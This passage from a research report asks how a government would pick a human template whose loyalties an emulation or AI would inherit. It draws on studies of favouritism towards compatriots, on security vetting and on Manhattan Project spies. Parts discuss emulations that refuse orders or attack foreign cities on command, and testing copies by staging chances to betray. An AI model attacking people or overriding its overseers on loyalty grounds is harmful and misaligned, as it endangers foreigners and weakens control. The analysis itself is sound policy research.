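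On average, people gave away 41 percent of their units, and they gave more to compatriots than to foreigners and unidentified partners. The gap was 0.22 standard deviations, which psychologists would call small. It was positive in all 42 nations and statistically significant in 39 of them. Romano, Gross and De Dreu (2024) later used the same data to compare individuals in *The nasty neighbor effect in humans*. They found that 48 percent gave more to compatriots than to everyone else, 32 percent gave less, and 20 percent gave the same amount to both. Because each person made only four decisions per kind of partner, some people who don't care about nationality will have ended up in the first two groups by chance. Even so, clearly not everyone favored compatriots, although people in every nation did on average.

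In most countries the money was hypothetical, which could have affected the results. But in Brazil, India and Poland, the researchers randomly assigned some participants to play for real money, and the gap was about the same.

This experiment included China, which is missing from the main surveys of national pride. The gap was 0.38 in China, 0.32 in Russia, 0.23 in the United States and 0.17 in Britain. With about 400 people per nation, each figure could be off by roughly 0.1, so the difference between China and the United States is barely detectable. The nine countries that also appear in the earlier table of general pride rank in a fairly similar order here, with Venezuela highest and Sweden lowest in both, but nine countries measured fifteen years apart are weak evidence. The gap varied far less between nations (standard deviation 0.13) than within them (1.25). Some of the individual variation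 must be noise, but a candidate's nationality would still be a very poor predictor of how strongly that person favours compatriots.

The private decisions tested the theory that people favour compatriots to earn a good reputation among them. If the theory were right, the gap should have disappeared when nobody was watching, but publicity made people somewhat more generous to everyone and left the gap unchanged. The test is not decisive, because a website that lists choices under a nickname is a weak form of publicity. Still, it gives no reason to hope that an emulation working in secret, with no compatriots to impress, would be less partial than one working in public.

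### Some foreigners fare better than others

Romano and colleagues compared compatriots with foreigners in general. In *Cross-national social preferences across 25 nations* (PNAS Nexus, November 2025), Clemens, Orifici and colleagues studied how people treat foreigners from particular countries. In their experiment, 6,182 people divided a currency called Talers between themselves and a recipient from each of 25 nations. They made six choices for each nation, each time picking from nine possible divisions. The researchers paid each participant for one randomly chosen decision, so the stakes were real. Recipients could not respond.

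The result for each pair of nations is an angle. Froehlich, Dorrough and colleagues, in *Similarity Predicts Cross-National Social Preferences*, who used the same method in an earlier study of 2,889 people in 10 nations, give the formula:

$$\theta = \arctan\left(\frac{\text{average given to the other} - 50}{\text{average kept for oneself} - 50}\right)$$

At 0°, people take as much as they can for themselves without trying to hurt the other person. At 45°, they value the other's payoff as much as their own. Below −12°, they are competitive, meaning they will accept less money to leave the other person further behind.

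According to idw's *People like to share*, the press release for the 25-nation study, almost 90 percent of participants shared more with compatriots than with foreigners. They also gave more to people from culturally similar nations and to those whose national stereotype resembled their own, and less to people from nations with which their own had a past or present conflict. People in wealthy nations were especially generous to people in poorer ones. Recipients from Ghana and Kenya received the most, while those from the United States and China received the least. American wealth probably explains part of the American result, but these are also the two countries most likely to race each other to advanced AI.

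The finding about similarity is compatible with Romano and colleagues' report that national parochialism is "independent of cultural distance", because the two teams tested different things. Romano and colleagues compared how strongly people in pairs of nations, such as Japan and Mexico, preferred partners from their own nation. They found that the strength of this preference did not differ more when the two cultures were further apart. Clemens and colleagues found that people give less to a foreigner from a distant culture than to one from a similar culture. Every nation could favour its own members by the same average amount while its people still ranked foreigners by how familiar they seem. The results of Froehlich and colleagues make this reading more likely, because they used what appears to be the same measure of cultural distance as Romano and colleagues, and it predicted how generously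 people treated particular foreigners.

The share of people who favour compatriots is harder to reconcile, at 48 percent in one study and almost 90 percent in the 25-nation study. The 25-nation study measured each person's generosity much more finely, so it was more likely to detect weak preferences. It also asked about 25 nationalities one after another, which may have made participants think more about nationality. Nobody has run both games on the same people, so it is unclear how much each difference matters.

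### Caring, expecting and disliking

People might give less to foreigners because they care less about them, expect less from them in return, or dislike them. *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism* (Everett, Faber and Crockett, 2015) notes that researchers often cannot tell preferences about other people's welfare from beliefs about how those people will behave. The difference matters a great deal for a human template, because accurate statistics could correct a copy's mistaken beliefs about foreigners but would not make it care more about them.

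The dictator game is one way to separate caring about other people from expectations about how they will behave, because one player divides some money and the other only receives it. Balliet, Wu and De Dreu (2014), in *In-group favoritism in cooperation*, combined the results of many experiments and found that people favoured members of their own group by 0.19 standard deviations in such games, compared with 0.42 in games like the prisoner's dilemma, where each player's payoff depends on both choices. Taken at face value, a little under half of the favouritism remains when the other person can do nothing in return. This is only a rough guide, since different people played the different games, and the groups ranged from real ones to ones the experimenters had just invented. But in the 25-nation study, where recipients were also passive, nearly everyone still favoured compatriots.

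Expectations seem to explain much of the rest. Many people are willing to give in a prisoner's dilemma if they think their partner will too, whereas a purely selfish player gives nothing, whatever they expect. Romano and colleagues asked participants after each decision what they expected their partner to give. Participants expected more from compatriots, and these expectations were linked to how strongly they favoured compatriots. This is a correlation, and some participants may have adjusted their stated expectations to justify what they had just done.

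Dorrough and Glöckner (2016), in *Multinational investigation of cross-societal cooperation*, ran a real-money experiment with representative samples from Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Mexico and the United States. Participants' expectations about a partner's nation predicted cooperation better than anything else measured. They also found that people across countries shared the same stereotypes about who would cooperate, and that these stereotypes correlated negatively with how people from those nations behaved. Romano, Gross and De Dreu (2022), in *Conflict misperceptions between citizens and foreigners across the globe*, found similar errors about competition. Their 12,863 participants in 51 countries misjudged how hard foreigners would compete and so competed against them too much or too little.

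Good information about foreigners could therefore narrow the gap between how an emulation treats them and how it treats compatriots, without any change in its values. The gap would narrow even more if the emulation were so powerful that it didn't need foreigners to cooperate, because then it would treat them worse only if it cared less about them or was hostile to them.

Hostility has the least support of the three, at least in ordinary circumstances. If people disliked foreigners, they would give them less than they give a partner of unknown nationality. Romano and colleagues tested for this and concluded that people were favouring compatriots rather than punishing foreigners. Balliet and colleagues reached the same conclusion from a larger set of experiments. As Romano and colleagues acknowledge, though, the prisoner's dilemma is a poor test of hatred, because the worst a player can do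 to anyone is give nothing.

Romano, Gross and De Dreu gave an attacker and a defender 10 units each and let them secretly spend some on a contest. All the units they spent were lost. If the attacker spent more than the defender, the attacker took everything the defender had left. In 51 countries, people spent more against compatriots than against foreigners, both when attacking and when defending. The researchers had predicted the opposite. In a follow-up with 400 people in Britain, the same participants trusted compatriots more than foreigners with their money in one game but attacked them harder in another. The researchers link this to competition for scarce resources within a group. The result is evidence against a general urge to harm foreigners, but the stakes were only a few minutes' wages, so it doesn't show how people would act in a war.

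The exceptions involve particular countries. In the study by Froehlich and colleagues, 9 percent of Germans were competitive towards Americans, meaning they would pay to make an American worse off, compared with 2 percent towards Swedes. Clemens and colleagues found that conflict between two nations lowers their citizens' generosity towards each other.

Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues (2025), in *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict*, offer a formula that keeps these motives apart. A person's satisfaction is

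$$u = x + \alpha x_i + \gamma x_o$$

where $x$ is the person's own payoff, $x_i$ the payoff of someone in their group and $x_o$ the payoff of an outsider. If $\gamma$ equals $\alpha$, the person is impartial. If $\gamma$ is positive but smaller than $\alpha$, they care about outsiders less. If it is negative, they want outsiders to lose. For anyone with a positive $\alpha$, the partiality weight w of this report is simply $\gamma/\alpha$, and hostility corresponds to a w below zero, which the scale from 0 to 1 leaves out. Böhm and colleagues measured these preferences in groups such as students from different faculties and fans of two rival German football clubs. About 94 percent of their measurements fell into types that were either impartial or only "weakly parochial". The same people's parochialism also varied from one outside group to another, which the researchers had not anticipated.

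This variation makes a loyal template more worrying. Hostility may be rare towards foreigners in general, but it is most likely towards a rival's citizens, and they are the foreigners who matter most in a race.

Choosing a kind template may not help as much as one would hope. *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries* describes an experiment in which generous people discriminated between insiders and outsiders more than selfish people did. This pattern held in most of the countries but reversed in some. It probably arises because selfish people give little to anybody, so they have little to withhold from outsiders. A project that looked for a warm-hearted person could therefore choose someone who is warm mostly toward compatriots.

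### Why the cooperation gap does not reveal w

The gap of 0.22 standard deviations cannot be converted into a partiality weight using this game. Suppose a player values each unit that goes to the partner at $a$ times a unit of their own. A player who gives one unit loses 1 and the partner gains 2, so giving is worthwhile whenever $2a > 1$, or $a > 0.5$. On this simple account, the game shows only whether a player's $a$ is above or below 0.5.

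Someone who values compatriots at 0.9 and foreigners at 0.6 gives everything to both and so shows no gap, although w is 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67. Someone who values compatriots at 0.51 and foreigners at 0.49 gives everything to compatriots and nothing to foreigners, which is the largest gap possible, although w is about 0.96. The second person therefore looks far more partial than the first despite being far less so. Real players often give only some of their units, so their motives must be more complicated than this, and their expectations about the partner distort the gap further.

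To estimate w, researchers must have participants divide money between compatriots and foreigners without being able to keep any themselves. *Universalism* (Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden, 2025) did this in nationally representative surveys of about 64,000 people in 60 countries. Interviewers asked respondents to imagine splitting $1,000, or a comparable sum in local currency, between a random compatriot and a random person from anywhere in the world, both with the same standard of living. On average across countries, respondents gave the foreigner 37.5 percent.

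If a respondent gives $c$ to the compatriot and $f$ to the foreigner, and a sum of money $x$ adds $u(x)$ to a person's welfare, the best split maximises $u(c) + w\,u(f)$. That happens when $u'(c) = w\,u'(f)$, meaning that the last dollar does equal good in both places once the foreigner's welfare is discounted. Cappelen and colleagues work through the case in which welfare rises with the logarithm of money, so that each doubling adds the same amount. Then $u'(x) = 1/x$, and the weight follows from a single division:

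$$w = \frac{f}{c} = \frac{375}{625} = 0.6$$

So an average respondent would treat a foreigner's welfare as worth about three fifths of a compatriot's. This is probably the best single estimate available, but it depends heavily on the assumption of logarithmic utility. If the value of extra money falls faster, with $u'(x) = 1/x^2$, the same split implies a w of 0.36. If respondents take into account that both recipients already have, say, $10,000, then a few hundred dollars hardly changes what the next dollar is worth to either, and the split implies a w of about 0.98. Most people surely don't do this arithmetic in a telephone survey. Half of all the splits, including those between people in the same country, were exactly equal, which looks more like a rule of fairness than a calculation.

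An average may also match no individual respondent. If three quarters of respondents split the money equally and the rest gave it all to the compatriot, the foreigner would get 37.5 percent on average, but no respondent would have a w near 0.6. For a single template, the spread matters more than the mean. In the survey's overall measure, which also covers choices such as a friend against a stranger at home, country accounts for only 8.4 percent of the variation between individuals. That agrees with what Romano and colleagues found in their game. China, Israel and India were the least universalist countries on this measure, and Ethiopia was the most.

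The money was hypothetical here too. But earlier research by Enke and others had found that, in the United States, answers to such questions correlated with choices involving real money, and that people who split the money more equally gave less to local charities and more to national and international ones.

Cappelen and colleagues asked some respondents what they would do and others what would be morally right, and the two groups' answers hardly differed. Most people who favour compatriots evidently think they ought to, so a template would not necessarily see its own partiality as a weakness to correct.

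The survey also asked whether the national government should focus on helping the poor at home rather than abroad. On a four-point scale, where 1 means the strongest preference for the poor at home, the average answer ranged from about 1.3 among the least universalist respondents to about 1.7 among the most universalist. Even people who would split a gift equally with a foreigner tended to want their government to put its own poor first. The template for a state-led project might well apply the standard they hold for governments, in which case the money split would overstate how generously they would treat foreigners.

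A person's w also depends on which foreigners are involved. Germans in the study by Froehlich and colleagues had an average angle of 29° towards Swedes and 20° towards Americans. If the tangent of the angle measures the weight they put on the other person's payoff relative to their own, those weights are roughly 0.55 and 0.36. On that reading, an American's payoff counted for about two thirds as much as a Swede's, though both came from rich and friendly countries.

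### Foreign lives in wartime

*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017) describes a survey that the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino ran in 2015. They asked a representative sample of Americans to imagine a war with Iran. Respondents could continue a ground invasion that would kill an estimated 20,000 American soldiers, or end the war by dropping a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city, which would kill an estimated 100,000 civilians. Their paper *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?* reports that 56 percent preferred the bomb. Among other respondents, 67 percent preferred a conventional air strike that would kill the same number of civilians. In a more extreme version, according to Stanford News (2017), 60 percent said they would approve of killing 2 million Iranian civilians to prevent an invasion that might kill 20,000 Americans.

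If only the number of deaths mattered, these answers would set an upper limit on w. Preferring 100,000 Iranian deaths to 20,000 American deaths makes sense only if $100{,}000\,w < 20{,}000$, so w must be below 0.2. With 2 million Iranian deaths, w must be below 0.01.

| Evidence | Choice | What it implies about w |
|---|---|---|
| Romano and colleagues, 42 nations | Keep units or give them to a partner | Nothing definite |
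| Cappelen and colleagues, 60 countries | $625 to a compatriot, $375 to a foreigner | About 0.6, or anything from 0.36 to nearly 1 under other assumptions |
| Sagan and Valentino, United States | 67% (conventional) or 56% (nuclear) prefer 100,000 Iranian deaths to 20,000 American ones | Below 0.2 for those respondents, if only deaths count |
| Sagan and Valentino, United States | 60% approve of 2 million Iranian deaths to avoid 20,000 American ones | Below 0.01 for those respondents, if only deaths count |

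Respondents clearly weighed more than the number of deaths. The Americans in the scenario were soldiers whom their own government had sent to fight, and many people think a state owes its soldiers special protection. Respondents may also have wanted to win the war quickly, or thought that Iran had brought the attack on itself. These reasons are separate from how much a foreigner's welfare matters as such. Even the reluctance to attack was partly about the weapon, since responses differed between the nuclear and conventional versions although the civilian death toll was the same.

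The respondents also seem not to have weighed the numbers carefully. A majority still approved of the strike when the number of Iranian deaths was twenty times higher. Approving of a strike is not the same as preferring it, so the 56 and 60 percent figures are not directly comparable. But anyone with a fixed w between 0.01 and 0.2 would accept 100,000 deaths and reject 2 million. Many of these respondents may not have had a fixed w in mind, and they faced no consequences for sounding ruthless in a survey.

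Some respondents also hated Iranians. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* reports their written explanations. One respondent claimed that Iranians had danced in the streets after the attack on the twin towers, another called Islam a religion of fanatics who needed a lesson, and a third compared the victims to cockroaches. Such answers make the experiment a poor measure of how Americans value foreigners in general, but a more relevant measure of how people might value the citizens of a hated rival.

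The experiment started a debate in the journal International Security about whether the norm against killing civilians restrains people. Sagan and Valentino argue that most Americans' commitment to it is shallow when war puts their own soldiers at risk. Yet up to a third of respondents did not choose the conventional strike, even though rejecting it meant 20,000 American deaths. Some of them may have given Iranians a high weight, while others may believe that one must never bomb a city full of civilians, no matter how many lives it would save. A template with such a rule could be much safer for foreigners than its w suggests, and a survey only about dividing money would not reveal the rule.

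The gap between 0.6 and 0.01 is too large for one bad question to explain. People in the money survey were thinking of a random stranger from anywhere in the world, in peacetime, while the Americans in the other survey were thinking of a wartime enemy. A state racing another for advanced AI is in neither situation, but a crisis could quickly move it closer to war. The same template that would share a gift almost fairly with a foreigner might then accept enormous losses on the other side.

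## How a government would choose a template from its own citizens

No government has chosen a human template, so the best guide is how governments fill other posts in which one disloyal person could do great damage. They mostly choose their own citizens, and investigate candidates before appointing them. Requiring citizenship determines the template's nationality but has little effect on w, because people within a country differ so much. Investigation could affect w a great deal, depending on what the investigators look for.

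Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, used the selection of the first American astronauts as one model for choosing the first person to upload. They proposed a worldwide call for volunteers aged 21 to 65, then personality tests, then a long final stage in which the remaining candidates live with the research team. They wanted someone compassionate, averse to conflict and not much interested in power, and they would bar the project's staff and their relatives. Their criteria do not include loyalty to a state, but they expected armed forces to want emulations. A defence ministry could use the same procedure and have the observers look for loyalty, since living with candidates for months would reveal a good deal about their politics.

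### What American vetting looks for

ODNI, the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies, publishes the United States' criteria for deciding whom to trust with secrets in its *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017). Ordinarily only a citizen can get a security clearance, although an agency may give a foreigner limited access if it needs that person's skills. The guidelines also cover any post whose holder could seriously harm national security, even if the post gives no access to secrets. The template for a powerful AI system would presumably hold such a post.

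Ten of the thirteen guidelines cover matters such as debt, alcohol and crime, and the other three cover the candidate's attachment to the United States and other countries. Under "allegiance", officials look for support for sabotage, espionage or the violent overthrow of the government, and for signs that the candidate puts another country's interests above America's. Under "foreign influence", they consider whether relatives, friends or property abroad could divide the candidate's loyalty or expose the candidate to pressure. Under "foreign preference", they look for conduct that favours another country, such as taking a job with its government.

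Dual citizenship alone does not disqualify anyone. According to ClearanceJobs' *ODNI updates foreign passport policy* (2017), clearance holders throughout the government have been allowed to keep foreign passports since June 2017.

ODNI concedes that "there is no positive test for allegiance", only negative indicators. American vetting therefore removes people with warning signs but does not rank the rest by loyalty, so someone who passes could have a w of 0.1 or 0.9.

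But it may exclude some people with a w of 1. The guidelines accept foreign ties if officials can expect the candidate to resolve any conflict of interest in favour of the United States. An impartial candidate with a sister in Shanghai could not honestly promise that, because in some conflicts the foreigners would have more at stake. An impartial candidate without foreign ties would probably pass, since giving foreigners equal weight is not the same as putting another country first. The guidelines do not discuss impartiality, so this is an inference from their wording.

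Officials must resolve any doubt against the candidate, so a person can fail without having done anything disloyal. In Foreman (2026), a ruling on a defence contractor's employee, the judge found no disqualifying preference for a foreign country but still refused a security clearance because of foreign influence.

Some statistics support this caution. FEDCAS (2019), a security-clearance consultancy, cites a government study of Americans who spied against their country. Of those who had spied since 1990, 35 percent were naturalised citizens and 58 percent had relatives or close friends abroad. Naturalised citizens made up well under a tenth of American adults in that period, so they were over-represented. But the study could include only the spies whom investigators had found, and investigators may look harder at people with foreign ties. Spying is also so rare that almost all naturalised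 citizens are loyal, even if they are several times more likely to spy than other citizens.

When disloyalty is rare, even accurate vetting rejects many loyal candidates for each disloyal one it catches. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 would betray the country, and vetting catches 80 percent of disloyal candidates but wrongly rejects 5 percent of loyal ones. It would reject about 62 loyal candidates for each disloyal one it caught. Among those who passed, the share who were disloyal would fall from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 4,700. A government choosing one template from a large pool could easily accept losing that many loyal candidates.

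The guidelines do not apply to the president, the vice president, members of Congress or Supreme Court justices, who get access to secrets through their office. No existing vetting rule would prevent a president from becoming the template. Feygin and colleagues' ban on project staff would not obviously exclude a head of government either, and a leader worried about the template's loyalty might find serving as the template the most attractive solution.

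### Astronauts and officials in China

Astronauts are a useful comparison because a state picks very few of them, trains them at great expense and presents them as representatives of the nation. According to NASA's *Becoming an Astronaut*, only US citizens can apply, though they may also hold a second citizenship. Partners such as Canada and Japan select their own astronauts, so each government chooses from its own people even in a joint programme.

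China required more than citizenship when it chose the first astronaut from Hong Kong. According to *Hong Kong Payload Expert Participates in Shenzhou-23 Manned Spaceflight Mission*, from Hong Kong's Innovation, Technology and Industry Bureau, candidates had to be Chinese nationals with a doctorate, and they and their immediate family had to be "patriots" who uphold the Chinese constitution. The Hong Kong government recommended 40 of the 120 applicants, and the national space agency chose one, Lai Ka-ying, who was in orbit from May to November 2026. A Chinese newspaper report, *港澳载荷专家成功入选* (2024) ("Payload experts from Hong Kong and Macau selected"), quotes the astronaut programme's chief designer, Huang Weifen, as saying that the last stage of selection involved inquiries and visits.

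American officials ask whether a foreign relative could put pressure on the candidate, while the Chinese rule concerns what the relatives believe, presumably on the assumption that members of a family tend to be similarly patriotic.

Article 43 of China's law on state secrets requires the authorities to review everyone in a secret post, and those people must have good "political quality" and good conduct (NPC Observer, *Law on Guarding State Secrets 2024 Revision Comparison Chart*, 2024). They need permission to travel abroad, and they face limits on travel and employment for a time after leaving the post. The law does not exclude foreigners outright, since Article 37 leaves cases in which foreign staff need to know a secret to other state rules.

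The South China Morning Post's *China's Communist Party is looking for a new generation of leaders* quotes Chen Xi, then the party's personnel chief, who called loyalty the most important "political quality". He wrote that the first criterion for promoting officials is whether they are loyal to the party, and that those who fail this test "will not be chosen no matter how capable they are". Loyalty to the party is not necessarily the same as loyalty to China.

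In practice the party also needs people who can run things. *Transitional meritocracy*, a study of its personnel system, describes how the party tried to balance political loyalty against professional competence, and gave competence more weight as the economy modernised. A government choosing a template would have to strike a similar balance, because thousands of copies of a very loyal but mediocre person would be poorly suited to scientific research.

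A state can also strengthen loyalty after choosing someone. *The Political Socialisation of Cadres in Party Schools* describes party schools as an important part of Xi Jinping's efforts to make officials more loyal as well as better administrators. Feygin and colleagues suggested a training period before the scan so that researchers could get to know the candidates and the candidates could reconsider. A government could also use this period for political education, and the emulation would start with whatever attitudes the course had produced.

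### Who works on state-led AI projects

The largest American state-led project is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 to speed up science with AI. It shows whom a government will accept on an AI project it considers vital, though it doesn't involve human templates. Federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to it across 278 projects by July 2026, according to *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026).

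The Federal Register's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), the founding order, compares the effort to the Manhattan Project and mentions "brilliant American scientists", but it contains no citizenship rule. It requires the highest standards of vetting for anyone who uses the mission's resources, and it also tells officials to look for opportunities to collaborate internationally. Other rules may still keep foreigners out. Morgan Lewis' *White House Launches Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI-Enabled Scientific Discovery* (2025) warned companies that working with the Energy Department could bring restrictions on foreign nationals' access.

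In January 2026, eleven US senators asked the energy secretary to exclude all Chinese citizens from the national laboratories, according to The Tribune's *US senators urge ban on Chinese citizens at national labs*. The Energy Department had approved about 3,200 of them to work there in the 2024 fiscal year. The senators argued that vetting could not solve the problem, because Chinese law obliges citizens to help their country's intelligence services and Beijing can intimidate people who live abroad. Their argument is about what a government can force people to do, so it would apply even to a Chinese physicist who preferred the United States.

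Khawam and Schnabel (2026), in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, argue for judging individuals by risk instead, so that American AI companies can keep recruiting the best researchers from abroad. The White House's 2025 National Security Strategy said that global talent "undercuts American workers", but its August 2026 science strategy aims to attract "top-tier global talent" in fields important to national security, as Graham (2026) reports in *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research*.

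Governments accept foreign researchers because they need them, but they have much less need for a foreign template. A project may need thousands of skilled engineers, more than one country can easily supply, but only one template, and a large country has plenty of suitable people. A government could therefore employ foreigners throughout the project and still insist on copying a citizen.

A government might also choose its template in a hurry. LawAI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) finds that most American experts in AI security work outside government and that clearance procedures are too slow to bring them in during a crisis. A ministry under pressure would probably look first at people who already have clearance, such as officers, intelligence officials and weapons scientists. They have all chosen to work for the state, so even before any testing they are likely to be more attached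 to it than the average citizen.

### Fuchs, Hall and the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, relied heavily on people born abroad. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when his team started the first nuclear reactor in December 1942. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at the Los Alamos laboratory, had left Germany in the 1930s and became an American only in 1941. Edward Teller and Leo Szilard came from Hungary. A rule that admitted only native-born Americans would have excluded some of the project's best physicists.

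Klaus Fuchs's espionage is the argument for such a rule. He had joined the Communist Party as a student in Germany, fled to Britain in 1933 and started work on the British bomb project in 1941. He began passing secrets to the Soviet Union the same year, so he was already a spy when he became a British subject in 1942. Britain sent him to the United States at the end of 1943, and the Americans relied on British assurances about him. He gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb while working at Los Alamos, and confessed to spying in 1950.

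Theodore Hall's case shows that being born in a country does not guarantee loyalty to it. Hall was born in New York, and Los Alamos recruited him from Harvard as an 18-year-old physicist. In the autumn of 1944 he offered the Soviets what he knew about the atomic bomb. Two other Americans at the laboratory, David Greenglass and Oscar Seborer, also passed secrets, so three of the four spies now known to have worked there were born in the United States.

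Citizenship was a poor sign of loyalty in both cases. Fuchs swore allegiance to a country while betraying it, and Hall had been a citizen all his life. Excluding the foreign-born would have stopped Fuchs, but for the wrong reason, since he spied for a country where he had never lived, not the one where he was born. He and Hall shared a sympathy for communism.

Vetting failed too, for a different reason in each case. British security officers had reports of Fuchs's communist past but let him work because the project needed him. Hall was so young that he had hardly any past to investigate. A government choosing a template could avoid both mistakes more easily than the Manhattan Project could, because it would not depend on one irreplaceable physicist and could consider only people with a thirty-year record. But Fuchs also deceived close colleagues for eight years, which suggests even long observation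 can fail when someone is determined to hide his loyalties.

Emulation would give vetting officers a new way to test loyalty. Engineers could start a copy of the candidate, stage an opportunity to betray the country, and watch what the copy does. They could then repeat the test with variations on fresh copies that don't remember the earlier attempts. Many people would consider this a serious wrong to the copies, but if the test worked, it would reveal much more than an interview.

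These cases are about keeping secrets, and a person who keeps secrets well may still treat foreigners badly. Hall later explained that he had feared what might happen if only the United States had the bomb. Someone who cared as much about foreigners' safety as Americans' might reason the same way, although it is doubtful that helping Stalin served humanity. Vetting that reliably excluded people like Hall might also exclude some of the people foreigners would most want as a template.

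### Loyal to the people, the constitution or the government

So far, "loyalty" has covered attachments that can conflict. A person can be loyal to the welfare of their compatriots, to the country's constitution, or to the government of the day. States ask for different loyalties in their military oaths. American officers swear to defend the Constitution, and enlisted soldiers also promise to obey the president. Chinese soldiers pledge to obey the Communist Party.

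The difference matters when a government gives an order that many of its citizens would condemn. Major General Xu Qinxian had presumably passed every political test on his way to commanding a group army, but in May 1989 he refused to lead his troops into Beijing against demonstrators. The party expelled him, and a military court sentenced him to five years in prison.

But patriots also disobey in worse causes. In April 1961 four retired French generals seized Algiers, thinking they were saving France. They wanted to stop President de Gaulle from giving up Algeria, although French voters had just backed self-determination in a referendum.

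A simple rule can show when a patriot would refuse. Suppose an order would bring benefits $B$ to compatriots, do them harm $C$ and do foreigners harm $H$. Someone who cares only about people's welfare, with partiality weight w, carries it out if

$$B > C + wH$$

An order to shoot demonstrators does compatriots great harm ($C$) and little good ($B$), so such a patriot refuses it whatever weight $w$ they give to foreigners' lives. An order to attack a foreign city may do compatriots much good and little harm, but do enormous harm to foreigners ($H$). Suppose the attack saves 20,000 compatriots and kills a million foreigners. A patriot with a $w$ of 0.6 refuses, because they count the foreign deaths as equal to 600,000 compatriot deaths, which is more than the 20,000 saved. A patriot with a $w$ of 0.01 obeys, because they count the same deaths as equal to only 10,000. Someone loyal to a constitution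 asks whether the order is lawful, and someone loyal to the government does not weigh the good against the harm.

| Order | Loyal to the people | Loyal to the constitution | Loyal to the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore a lost election and stay in power | Refuses, unless convinced that citizens would be better off | Refuses | Obeys |
| Destroy a foreign city to save soldiers | Depends on w | Depends on the law | Obeys |
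| Give up territory under a lawful peace treaty | May refuse | Obeys | Obeys |

The last row shows why even a well-meaning government may prefer obedience to patriotism. Governments change their policies, make concessions and end wars, and they need their forces to follow. A patriot may instead act on their own view of what is good for the country. If a human soldier refuses an order, the government can dismiss them and give the order to another, but every copy of a template might refuse for the same reason at the same time.

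The case of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, shows that governments make this distinction. In 1954 a review board concluded that he was a loyal citizen but recommended, by two votes to one, against restoring his security clearance. One of its reasons was his lack of enthusiasm for the hydrogen bomb.

But an obedient template is riskier for a government that expects to lose power. A template that obeys whoever is in office will obey the opposition after the next election, and the opposition might use it to prevent any further elections. Parties that take turns in government therefore have a selfish reason to prefer a template loyal to the constitution. A ruling party that intends to stay in power has no such reason, and Chen Xi's loyalty test is roughly what one would expect from such a party. An American president who thought the next election could be avoided would have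 the same incentive as the Chinese party.

None of this helps foreigners much. Loyalty to a constitution protects citizens from their own government, but most constitutions give people abroad few rights. Foreigners would have to rely on the template's w, any moral rules it follows, or any laws of war it takes seriously.

### How far selection could shift loyalty

Choosing carefully can produce a very unusual person. Suppose a government tests 1,000 candidates for loyalty and takes the one with the highest score. Assume that loyalty and test scores both follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.5. On average, the best of 1,000 scores lies 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. Because the test is imperfect, only half of that lead carries over to loyalty itself:

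$$0.5 \times 3.24 \approx 1.6$$

The winner is therefore expected to be about 1.6 standard deviations more loyal than the average candidate, or more loyal than about 95 percent of candidates. There is still roughly a 3 percent chance that the winner is less loyal than average but tested well.

The result depends much more on the quality of the test than on the number of candidates:

| Correlation between test and loyalty | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 | Best of 10,000 |
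|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.1 |

The assumed correlation of 0.5 is probably optimistic. The best hiring tests have about that correlation with job performance, and a loyalty test has the further problem that every candidate knows which answers the examiner wants. However, experiments on copies could raise the correlation well above 0.5.

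Ordinary vetting has a much weaker effect. If a government used the same test only to reject the 5 percent of candidates with the lowest scores, the average loyalty of the rest would rise by about 0.05 standard deviations. Using the test to find the most devoted candidate could have an effect thirty times as large.

Selection on this scale would easily outweigh differences between countries. In Romano and colleagues' game, the preference for compatriots varied nearly ten times as much within nations as between them. If a government selected for that preference, a shift of 1.6 within-country standard deviations would be more than fifteen times the typical difference between nations. This estimate is too high because much of the variation within nations is noise, but if only a quarter of the variance were real, the shift would still be about eight times the typical difference. A carefully chosen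 Swede could then favor compatriots far more than an average Venezuelan does, although the average Swede favors them less.

Selecting for education would tend to lower the template's loyalty, since university graduates usually have less general national pride. Suppose that all 1,000 candidates come from the most educated 2 percent of the population, and that education and loyalty correlate at −0.2. People in that group are on average 2.4 standard deviations above the mean in education, so their average loyalty would be about 0.5 standard deviations below the national average. The top scorer among them would still be about 1.1 standard deviations above the national average. For education to cancel the selection completely, the correlation would have to be around −0.6, far stronger than surveys usually find between schooling and political attitudes.

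The biggest uncertainty is whether the loyalty a government tests for correlates with a low w. A party official who never questions an order may have no particular feelings about foreigners. If loyalty and partiality correlate at only 0.3, choosing the most loyal of 1,000 candidates would raise partiality by about 0.5 standard deviations instead of 1.6. Education could then cancel the whole increase if its link with partiality is as strong as assumed above. A government that wanted only obedience might end up with a template that is no more nationalistic than its neighbours but would attack a foreign country if ordered to.

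## Whether national loyalty survives copying

After a government finds a loyal citizen, engineers still have to copy that person's loyalty. An emulation would start with whatever attachments the scanned brain contained, so most of the uncertainty is about how the copy would change afterwards. If the person is instead a value donor, engineers must infer those attachments from a record of what the person said and did, so the AI could start with the wrong ones.

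### What an emulation would inherit

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, points out that every copy of a saved emulation begins with the same motives and loyalties. For an exact emulation this is true almost by definition. If the template gave foreigners a w of 0.3 at the time of the scan, the emulation would too. Because engineers would be copying the whole brain, they would not have to find the neurons behind patriotism to reproduce it, and they could not easily leave it out.

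Even a perfect emulation would not always repeat its template's earlier answers. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) asked 1,052 Americans the same survey questions twice, two weeks apart, and people repeated their answers 79.5 percent of the time. A perfect emulation should therefore differ from its template's earlier answers about a fifth of the time, and an engineer who treated every mismatch as a copying error would try to fix an emulation that was already accurate.

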